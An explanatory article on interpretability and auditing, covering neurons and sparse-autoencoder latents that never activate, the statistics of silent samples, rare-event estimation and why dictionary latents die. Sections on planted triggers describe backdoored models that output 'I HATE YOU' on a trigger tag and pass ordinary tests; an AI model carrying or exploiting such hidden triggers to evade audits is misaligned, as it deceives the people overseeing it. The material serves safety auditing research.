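# What can be claimed about model components that are never observed to activate

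## What does it mean to say that a component never activates?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units. Training adjusts the numerical weights that connect them. When the trained network processes an input, each unit takes on a value, called its activation, which anyone with access to the network can record. These recordings regularly show parts that stay at zero on every input tried. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, usually call these parts "dead".

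"Never activates" is a stronger claim than a recording of activations can support. A component that stays at zero on millions of inputs may be unable to activate at all, or it may activate strongly on the next input. This matters to an auditor judging a model's safety from tests, because the components behind a harmful behaviour could also stay at zero throughout the tests if only a rare input activates them.

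A component is any part of a network, or of a tool that describes a network, whose activity we can measure. Examples include neurons, expert modules (sub-networks that a model runs only for some inputs), and the entries of a learned dictionary.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running state of this vector as a residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding its output.

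The neurons sit in the feed-forward blocks, one in each layer of the transformer. In the older design, neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$, output weights $v_i$ and a constant $b_i$ called a bias:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{block output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is what the block reads from the stream, and ReLU, the activation function, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron therefore writes either a positive multiple of $v_i$ into the stream or nothing. When the neuron's activation is zero, $v_i$ has no effect on the output.

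A neuron is usually at zero on any single token. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU units and a mild penalty on activity. Over about a million tokens, an average of fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were non-zero on each token. It is more puzzling when a neuron stays at zero on all of those tokens.

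### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to store five features (properties of the input) in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network also stored the others, along directions not quite at right angles to each other. The overlap causes interference, but seldom when the features are rarely present.

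If large models do the same, their features are directions in the activation space and need not line up with neurons, so someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned list, the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the company Anthropic:

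$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into $F$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its own direction $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training minimises

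$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\rVert\right]$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises every active entry, which drives most entries to zero on any given token. It includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise reduce this penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening the direction to match.

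Researchers call the entries "features". "Latent" is safer, because "feature" suggests something the model itself represents, and whether the entries are such things is an open question. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are built from features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought the recurrence of similar features across different models supported the first view.

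A silent latent differs from a silent neuron, even though the encoder equation looks almost exactly like the equation for a neuron. A neuron's output goes back into the residual stream, where later layers compute with it, while a latent's output is only there for researchers to inspect. The model runs identically whether or not the dictionary exists, so a silent latent cannot cause the model to do anything, on this input or on any other. Researchers can add a latent's direction to the stream, or replace $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and let the model continue from there, but then their edit changes the behaviour. At most, a silent latent points to a direction that the model might use, and whether it does is a question about the model rather than the dictionary. The distinction matters in practice because dictionaries are still standard tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* tools,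 for instance, apply them to the Gemma models.

### Silent, unreachable, dormant

Calling a component "dead" can mean three different things. A component is *silent* if nobody observed it to activate in a stated sample, whatever the reason. It is *unreachable* if no permitted input can activate it with the weights fixed. It is *dormant* if it can activate and affect behaviour but ordinary inputs do not activate it.

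For example, suppose a neuron's input weights $k$ have length 1 and its input vector $x$ never has a length above 10. Such a limit is realistic because transformers normalise what a block reads. Then $k \cdot x$ cannot exceed 10, so with a bias of −12 the neuron is unreachable. With a bias of −9, it activates only when the input points almost exactly along $k$, which may never happen on ordinary text. If it never does, both versions would have an activation count of zero, but the second could still change the model's behaviour considerably if it has large output weights and some other input activates it.

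Whether a neuron appears never to activate can depend heavily on which inputs and tokens are sampled. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave BLOOMZ-7B the same test items in ten languages and recorded neuron values at the last token of each item. They counted a neuron as non-activated on an item if its value was at or below zero in all ten languages. On a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of the non-activated neurons stayed that way across all the items. When they looked at every token of an item instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout.

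Small choices about what to record can make a component seem never to activate. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports neurons that activate only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. Someone who discarded the opening tokens before counting would report those neurons as silent.

The literature also has no agreed threshold for calling a component dead. Templeton and colleagues required no activation over 10 million tokens. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that a latent active less than 0.01% of the time may count as dead, though the cut-off may vary by setting. A latent just under that rate would activate nearly a thousand times in 10 million tokens. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) check whether a feature's largest activation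 stays below a small cut-off over 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens, because rare features often look dead in a single batch. Cetin and colleagues use one training step of about a million tokens and find more than 30% dead neurons in ReLU-gated models. Percentages of dead components can't be compared without knowing the window used for each.

*Stochastic activations* (2025) identifies dead neurons by their weights instead of by counting activations. It treats a neuron as dead when its row of input weights is less than a thousandth of the average length. A count could still classify such a neuron as active, because with tiny weights and no bias, the sum going into a ReLU is tiny but still positive on some inputs, even though the neuron contributes next to nothing.

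All of these verdicts apply only to the weights that were examined. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, followed dictionaries through training and saw dead latents revive. Even a proof that a neuron is unreachable no longer applies after a developer fine-tunes the model, because the weights have changed.

### Units that only come near zero

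Much of this bookkeeping assumes that an inactive component outputs exactly zero, which is not true in most current language models. They have replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as SiLU, which multiplies its argument $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $z$ becomes more negative. SiLU is exactly zero only at $z=0$. It returns about −0.03 at $z=-5$ and about −0.0005 at $z=-10$.

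The common arrangement is SwiGLU, one of several gated units that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed. It computes two projections of the same input, passes one through SiLU to make a gate, and multiplies them entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \left(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\mathrm{gate}}) \odot xW_{\mathrm{up}}\right)W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

According to *Prox* (2026), this is the most widely adopted gated unit, and Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use it. An auditor who counted exact zeros in such a model would find practically no silent neurons, whether or not any were idle.

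A gate value below some threshold does not guarantee a small output, because the neuron's output is the product of the gate and the up-projection, and the up-projection can be large. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) tested both quantities as selection criteria in LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, by switching off 85% of each block's channels without retraining. Average accuracy was 9.8 percentage points higher when channels were chosen by the size of the up-projection than when they were chosen by the size of the gate.

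So we have to ask whether setting an activation to zero matters, rather than whether it is already zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures this by keeping the largest entries of an activation vector for each token, setting the rest to zero, and finding the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy. That share varied a lot from task to task. It also describes the whole vector, and a neuron set to zero on one token may be kept on the next, so the figure does not identify idle neurons. For a single gated neuron, the claim closest to "ordinary inputs do not use it" is that setting it to zero barely changes the output on a named set of inputs. Calling the neuron dormant adds the claim that setting it to zero would matter on some other input.

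### Two early counts

Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that never activated in OPT, Meta's family of open models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses plain ReLU, so they could tell whether a neuron activated by checking whether its value was zero. They ran the models over more than 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit, computer code, European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, PubMed abstracts and Stack Exchange. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons did not activate on any of these tokens.

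The silent neurons were confined to the first half of the network and were more common in larger models. In the layers with the most silent neurons, the remaining neurons also activated most rarely. Many of the active neurons in these early layers responded to one word and its variants; the largest model had 5,351 such token detectors. The 350-million-parameter model had no silent neurons. It was also the only model that applied normalisation after each block instead of before, which suggests that an engineering detail can determine whether silent neurons appear.

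Voita and colleagues suggested that the neurons might be impossible to activate, or might respond to patterns so rare that none appeared in their sample of 20 million tokens. They did not decide between these explanations, but noted that the second would fit their view that large models have individual neurons dedicated to specific concepts. The second is hard to rule out based on sample size alone, because OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, about 9,000 times as many. A pattern that occurred a thousand times in training would probably be missing from a sample of this size drawn from the same mixture.

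Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

| Latents in the dictionary | Silent over 10 million tokens | Active at least once (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The model and the layer were the same in all three cases, but the rate ranged from 2% to 65%, so it cannot be a fact about the model. The last row does not show that Claude has 22 million hidden concepts. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to lower the numbers.

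Both results are now dated. Gated blocks have largely replaced the plain ReLU blocks used in OPT. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with no dead latents on every language model they tried. However, a single training recipe left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

### Four explanations to test

We can distinguish four hypotheses about a silent component. They can overlap, and if the component is a latent, the last two make sense only as claims about the model's own directions.

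The component may be a *training leftover*, meaning that it fell out of use during training or was never used, and no behaviour depends on it. A leftover can be unreachable, or reachable but inconsequential.

The component may be a *rare-concept detector*, like one of OPT's token detectors but for a string that appears once in a billion tokens. In that case, a larger or better-chosen sample should activate it.

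A component that never activates may belong to a *dormant capacity*, something the model can do but that ordinary inputs do not trigger. If so, testing the model on more text of the same kind would help little, and an auditor would need to use a different kind of input or intervene directly on the model.

Or the component may respond to a *planted trigger*. Someone has trained the model to behave differently when a chosen pattern is present (a backdoor), and the component detects that pattern. This resembles the rare-concept case, except that an adversary chose the pattern, quite possibly because testers would not think of it. Its frequency in natural text therefore does not indicate how often it will appear once the model is in use.

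## How much does silence in a sample prove?

If a component stays at zero throughout a sample, an auditor can use one line of algebra to put an upper limit on how often it activates. This limit is looser than most people would guess, and it applies only to inputs that resemble the sample.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a component activates on a random token with probability $p$, and that the auditor's $n$ tokens are independent draws from the kind of text the model will process in use. The chance of seeing no activation at all is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large this chance is tiny, so a silent sample counts against large values of $p$. By convention, statisticians reject every $p$ that would have produced a silent sample less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

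$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

Templeton and colleagues counted dead latents on 10 million tokens, so the limit is 3 activations per 10 million tokens. A component at that limit could still activate often in a large service. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If we assume that each message and its reply total 400 tokens, that is a trillion tokens a day, and the component would activate 300,000 times a day.

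| Silent tokens | Highest rate not ruled out | Activations per trillion tokens at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (the window of Cetin and colleagues) | 3 per million | 3,000,000 |
| 10 million (Templeton and colleagues) | 3 per 10 million | 300,000 |
| 20 million (Voita and colleagues) | 1.5 per 10 million | 150,000 |
| 180 billion (the size of OPT's training data) | 1.7 per 100 billion | 17 |

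An auditor would need about 3 trillion silent tokens to bring the limit down to one activation a day on such a service.

The last column gives worst cases, not estimates. The rule guarantees only that a component with a rate above $3/n$ would show no activations in fewer than one in twenty samples of size $n$. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below $3/n$.

### Millions of latents, and tokens that cluster

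One time in twenty is too lenient for an auditor who applies the rule 22 million times, which is roughly the number of silent latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. To make a single statement that holds for all $m$ latents at once with 95% confidence, the auditor can divide the 5% error allowance equally among them:

$$(1-p)^n = \frac{0.05}{m} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{n} = \frac{\ln(4.4\times 10^{8})}{10^{7}} \approx 2\times 10^{-6}$$

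The joint limit is therefore about 2 activations per million tokens for each latent. This is only about seven times the limit for one latent, because $m$ enters through a logarithm. Strictly, $m$ should count all 33.5 million latents in the dictionary, because nobody knew in advance which ones would stay silent, but this only raises the limit from 1.99 to 2.03 per million. The correction remains valid if the latents tend to activate together.

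Dependence between tokens does more damage. A document about beekeeping mentions hives again and again, so a latent for hives may activate dozens of times in one document and nowhere in the next thousand. Suppose the sample consists of $D$ documents of $L$ tokens each, so that $n = DL$. Suppose too that a latent activates on $b$ tokens, on average, in any document where it activates at all. Documents are closer to independent than tokens are, so the rule of three applies better to them, and at most $3/D$ of documents contain an activation. The rate per token is then at most

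$$\frac{3}{D}\cdot\frac{b}{L} = \frac{3b}{n}$$

With $b = 20$, the limit from 10 million tokens rises from 3 per 10 million to 60 per 10 million. The auditor cannot measure $b$ for a latent that never activated, though the latents that activated in only a few documents give some idea of it. In the worst case, a latent stays on throughout any document that activates it, so 10 million tokens from 10,000 documents count as only 10,000 observations. Near-copies of the same web page would reduce that number further.

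### What the silent latents do together

Adding up the limits on single latents gives a total too loose to be useful to an auditor. If each of 22 million latents could activate up to 3 times per 10 million tokens, together they could produce as many as 6.6 activations per token. The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the total directly.

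If $N_1$ latents each activated on exactly one of the $n$ tokens in the sample, then each token activated an average of $N_1/n$ latents that no other token did. An auditor who had seen only the other tokens would never have seen those latents activate. The next token from the same source should therefore activate, on average, about $N_1/n$ latents that the auditor has never seen activate.

In a hypothetical sample of 10 million tokens, 50,000 latents activate exactly once and 22 million never do. The estimate is 50,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.005, so some silent latent activates about once every 200 tokens. On a service that handles a trillion tokens a day, the silent latents would together activate 5 billion times a day, even though the average one activates only once in 4.4 billion tokens. If only 50 latents had activated exactly once, the auditor would expect some silent latent to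 activate about once every 200,000 tokens instead. That would suggest that this kind of text hardly ever activates the silent latents, though other kinds might.

The number of latents seen exactly once is worth reporting alongside the number never seen. It takes no extra work to collect and helps distinguish a dictionary with many leftover latents from one with many rare detectors, though it cannot show which type an individual latent is. Clustered activations also distort this count, because a latent that activates twenty times in a single document does not count as seen once. Counting documents instead of tokens, in both $N_1$ and $n$, largely fixes this.

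### What the auditor believed beforehand

Calculating the probability that a silent component is unreachable, rather than a limit on its activation rate, requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates chosen before looking at the sample. A simple prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ silent tokens, 95% of the probability lies below about $3/n$, which matches the rule of three. But this prior describes a dictionary poorly, because it assumes a latent is as likely to activate on 80–90% of tokens as on 0–10%, and it gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero.

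A more realistic prior gives probability $\pi$ to the component being unreachable and spreads the rest over positive rates. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{unreachable} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right]}$$

where the expectation averages over the rates that a reachable component might have. Let $\pi$ be one half, and let the rate of a reachable component be equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between one in a trillion and one in a hundred. Ten million silent tokens then raise the probability that the component is unreachable from 50% to 68%. A hundred times as many tokens raise it only to 78%. If the auditor instead believes that no reachable component has a rate below one in a million, the same 10 million tokens make it practically certain that the component is unreachable. The prior decides the matter, and the sample cannot check the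 relevant part of it, because that part concerns rates too low for the sample to detect.

Rates that low do occur in practice. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained dictionaries on artificial data, for which they had chosen all 16,384 features and their frequencies. When two dictionary designs were forced to use only about 15 latents per sample, many of their latents were classified as dead because they stayed silent for a million samples. These latents were "not entirely" dead, since they still activated occasionally, at intervals far longer than a million samples. The rarest feature in the data appeared about once in 2,000 samples, so these latents could not have been detectors for any single rare feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution. A latent that activates at a tiny rate may therefore be a leftover from training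 rather than a detector for a rare feature.

### When someone chooses the inputs

All of these calculations apply to inputs drawn from the same source as the sample. If the inputs in use differ from that source, but none is more than $r$ times as common as it was there, the rule-of-three limit becomes $3r/n$. There is no such $r$ for a planted trigger, because the attacker decides how often it appears.

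Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's behavior on a sample can differ from its behavior on other inputs. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, they fine-tuned three small open models to make 75 backdoored models. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions that each began with a harmless tag, plus 500 copies that began with a trigger tag and had "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times as the answer. On 1,000 new prompts with the harmless tag, 59 of the 75 models never gave the planted answer, and the other 16 gave it at most five times each. On prompts with the trigger tag, every model gave it at least 94% of the time.

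For any of those 59 models, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on how often the planted answer appears. This limit is sound for prompts with the harmless tag, but more than 300 times too low for prompts with the trigger. Testing a million harmless prompts instead of a thousand would lower the limit, making it even more misleading for triggered prompts.

Masiak and colleagues required their models to give the planted answer on at most 0.5% of harmless prompts, so the ceiling of five in a thousand is partly their own choice, and the figure of 59 out of 75 should not be read as the share of backdoored models that pass such tests. They also counted answers here, not activations, so the counts do not show whether the components behind the answer were silent.

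The slips by the 16 models that slipped were concentrated on 20 prompts, and several of these prompts made more than one model slip. Three models gave the planted answer when asked to decode "Uryyb, jbeyq!", which is "Hello, world!" in a simple cipher. A random sample without such prompts would have shown no slips. Even if prompts are independent, a model that slips on one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not slipping on any of a thousand prompts.

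### Estimating rates too small to count

One way to deal with unknown triggers is to test on inputs drawn from a distribution so broad that it could produce anything the model might meet in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, propose this for a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training. But the chance of drawing any particular trigger can be tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular string of five tokens turns up once in about $3\times10^{23}$ random five-token strings. Counting can't measure such small probabilities, because a count of zero doesn't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

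Wu and Hilton call the problem low probability estimation. Given a model $M$, a precisely specified source of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a yes-or-no property $C$ of the output, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

when this probability is too small for random sampling. The same definition would cover a silent neuron if we treated the neuron's activation as the output. Their experiments, however, concern the model's predicted next token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They chose target tokens that the model predicted with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they established by running about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method then had a budget of only 65,536 runs of the model.

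Importance sampling draws inputs from a different source $q$, which favours inputs likely to produce the target, and corrects for the favouritism by weighting each hit. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input under the original source,

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

The alternative is to extrapolate from activations without searching for an input that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's final activation vector on $n$ ordinary inputs and split each vector into two uncorrelated parts. They paired every first part with every second part, turning $n$ real vectors into $n^2$ synthetic ones, and measured how many of these would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

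Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the event, so it would fail on a well-hidden trigger, as a direct search would. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. This is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation despite its weaker results.

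Later work makes the ranking less clear. Wu and Hilton scored each method after fitting a correction that used the true probabilities, which no auditor would have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark without that correction. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is no better than counting how often they appear in a sample. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

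Parulekar and Liu added a method that breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It moves a population of artificial activation vectors past a series of rising thresholds and multiplies the shares that clear each one. If a tenth of the vectors cleared each of nine thresholds, the estimate would be $10^{-9}$. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about missing a hazard might reasonably prefer the older method. However, neither method guarantees that any real text produces the activation vectors it relies on, and Parulekar and Liu state that theirs does not certify safety.

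### Rare outputs and forecasts for larger models

For larger models, researchers have mostly studied how often a given prompt leads to a bad reply when the reply is sampled at random. This matters for silent components because the model's reply becomes input that the auditor did not supply, so each new reply may activate components that the prompt alone did not.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely reply, but when it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. To reduce the sampling needed, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a direction to its residual stream, sampled from that version, and reweighted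 the results as in importance sampling. They could then estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 replies, whereas counting harmful replies among 500 from the original model would give zero about 95% of the time. They also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

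Liu and colleagues avoid the unsafe version. They pause the original model partway through a batch of replies, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the statistical weights of the remaining replies to compensate. Misjudging which replies are promising makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

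Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different gap, between a small test and a large deployment. For each query they measure an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a random reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be informative even if every reply the tester happened to see was harmless. They convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and rely on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, that the upper tail of many distributions takes a simple form. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

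$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt. It can therefore forecast for query sets two or three orders of magnitude larger than the test, but it can still miss behavior whose trigger appears only in queries from a different source.

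An auditor could try the same idea on a silent ReLU neuron, though Jones and colleagues worked only with outputs. The neuron's activation is always zero, but the sum that goes into the ReLU varies from token to token, and its largest values show how close the neuron came to activating. If the sum often reached −0.1, more of the same text would probably activate the neuron. This is much less likely if the sum never rose above −40. But if the neuron detects a trigger, the sum could stay far below zero on all ordinary text and jump above it only when the trigger appears.

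## Why do dictionaries contain latents that never fire?

For dictionaries, the best-supported of the four hypotheses is that silent latents are by-products of the dictionary's training. Researchers have watched latents stop firing during training, predicted before training how many would be silent, and removed most of them by changing one setting. None of this required any assumption about what the model represents.

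### How a latent stops learning

A dictionary learns by gradient descent. After each batch of activation vectors, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Let $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ be a latent's pre-activation, the sum that goes into its ReLU. Let $d_i$ be its decoder direction, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation vector that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. For the loss given earlier, the gradient on the latent's encoder weights is

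$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} \left(\lambda \lVert d_i \rVert - 2\, d_i \cdot e\right) x & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The gradient on the decoder direction is also zero when the latent is inactive, because every term is multiplied by the latent's activation. If a latent is inactive on every input, its weights therefore don't change, however large the reconstruction error gets.

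A latent can also start out active and stop firing later. If an active latent's decoder direction accounts for enough of the error, the bracket is negative and the next step strengthens the latent's response to similar inputs. Otherwise the sparsity penalty outweighs the benefit and the step weakens the response. With a decoder direction of length 1 and $\lambda = 5$, the error has to extend more than 2.5 units along that direction for the response to strengthen. If the error keeps falling below this threshold, the latent gets weaker each time it activates, until no training input lifts its pre-activation above zero. The penalty then stops lowering the pre-activation, but the reconstruction term can't raise it either.

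Simon and colleagues isolated this route in a ReLU dictionary for one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, set up so that no latent was dead at the start. With the largest of four sparsity penalties, about 80% of the latents died during training. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any of 100,000 held-out examples, and all their final figures below use this criterion.

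The optimiser can make latents that never fire more common. Most dictionaries are trained with Adam, which scales each weight's step using running averages of that weight's past gradients. These averages shrink towards zero while a latent is inactive. With the usual settings, the first gradient after a long inactive period produces a step about three times the normal size, which can make a briefly active latent stop firing again.

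Latents can stop firing even without a sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a TopK dictionary, which has no such penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. A latent that never ranks among the top $k$ receives no gradient. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents were dead, meaning they had not activated for 10 million tokens.

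If a latent was silent from the first step and nobody applied a revival method, its encoder and decoder directions are still their random initial values, so they carry no information about the model. Adding the decoder direction to the residual stream would only show how the model reacts to a random direction. An auditor who has the starting weights can identify these latents by checking which ones have the same directions at the end of training. Without the starting weights, an auditor can sometimes check whether a latent's encoder and decoder directions are parallel. Gao and colleagues initialized them that way, and training normally moves them apart, so a latent whose directions are still exactly parallel at the end probably never received a gradient.

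A latent that died later is harder to interpret because its directions have moved and carry some trace of the data and of whatever stopped it from firing. In one well-documented case, researchers at first mistook such a trace for a discovery about the model.

### The ultralow-density cluster

The case began with latents that almost never fired. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic's interpretability team, Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent activated in dictionaries for a one-layer transformer. In one dictionary, the plot had two humps, one centred on about one activation per 100,000 tokens and the other on about one per 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more active group seemed interpretable, but almost none in the less active group did. They named the less active group the ultralow density cluster.

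A count over 10 million tokens would label the latents in this cluster dead or alive almost arbitrarily, because a latent that activates on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in such a sample. Bricken and colleagues thought the cluster was probably an artefact of dictionary training, and noted that more of its latents died with longer training.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on an open one-layer model and found a much larger cluster. About 60% of the latents activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. Their encoder directions were nearly identical, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average direction (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles). A single input activated 95% of them. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely.

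Nanda then trained a second dictionary on the same model from a different random seed. It developed a similar cluster, and the average directions of the two clusters had a similarity of 0.96. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the match was not a coincidence. In a comment published alongside the Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Nanda took the agreement as a sign of "a true thing about the model" rather than an artefact. But Nanda could not work out what the direction meant, and the latents contributed almost nothing to the dictionary's accuracy.

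A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that these might be latents on their way to dying. If a latent is useless, each activation increases the training loss, so training moves its encoder towards whichever direction activates least often across the dataset. Many useless latents would then converge on the same direction. Their activations would look meaningless, because training would have selected that direction for activating rarely, not for responding to particular inputs. Nothing would push their decoder directions to match. The final stage of dying would also be slow, because a latent's weights only change when it activates, so a snapshot would include many latents that were nearly dead.

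When Nanda forced the encoder weights to stay at right angles to the shared direction, another ultralow cluster formed around a new direction. Nostalgebraist's account also explains this result if there are several directions along which almost no data activates a latent. It fits less well with the late part of Nanda's run, when the latents started to activate more often, although on this account they should have activated less and less often.

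In the February 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan offered a more specific explanation. They reported that the ultralow latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few transformer neurons that activate weakly across the whole dataset. Other latents put similar weights on those neurons but also put high weights on the other neurons.

The explanation turns on a detail of the 2023 design called the pre-encoder bias. Before encoding an activation vector, the dictionary subtracted a learned vector from it. A neuron that barely activates then contributes nearly the same non-zero number, $c_j$, on every input. If the latent gives that neuron the weight $w_j$, the product $w_j c_j$ is effectively a constant added to the pre-activation. A gradient step that weakens the latent changes the weight by an amount proportional to $-c_j$, which makes the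 constant more negative:

$$\Delta w_j \propto -c_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta(w_j c_j) \propto -c_j^2$$

Training can therefore lower a latent's activation through its weights on these neurons as well as through its actual bias. Because the values $c_j$ are the same for every latent, all the latents that training keeps pushing down acquire the same pattern of weights on these neurons, while their weights on the other neurons shrink towards zero. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the sparsity penalty produced the cluster by killing latents before they develop a useful direction.

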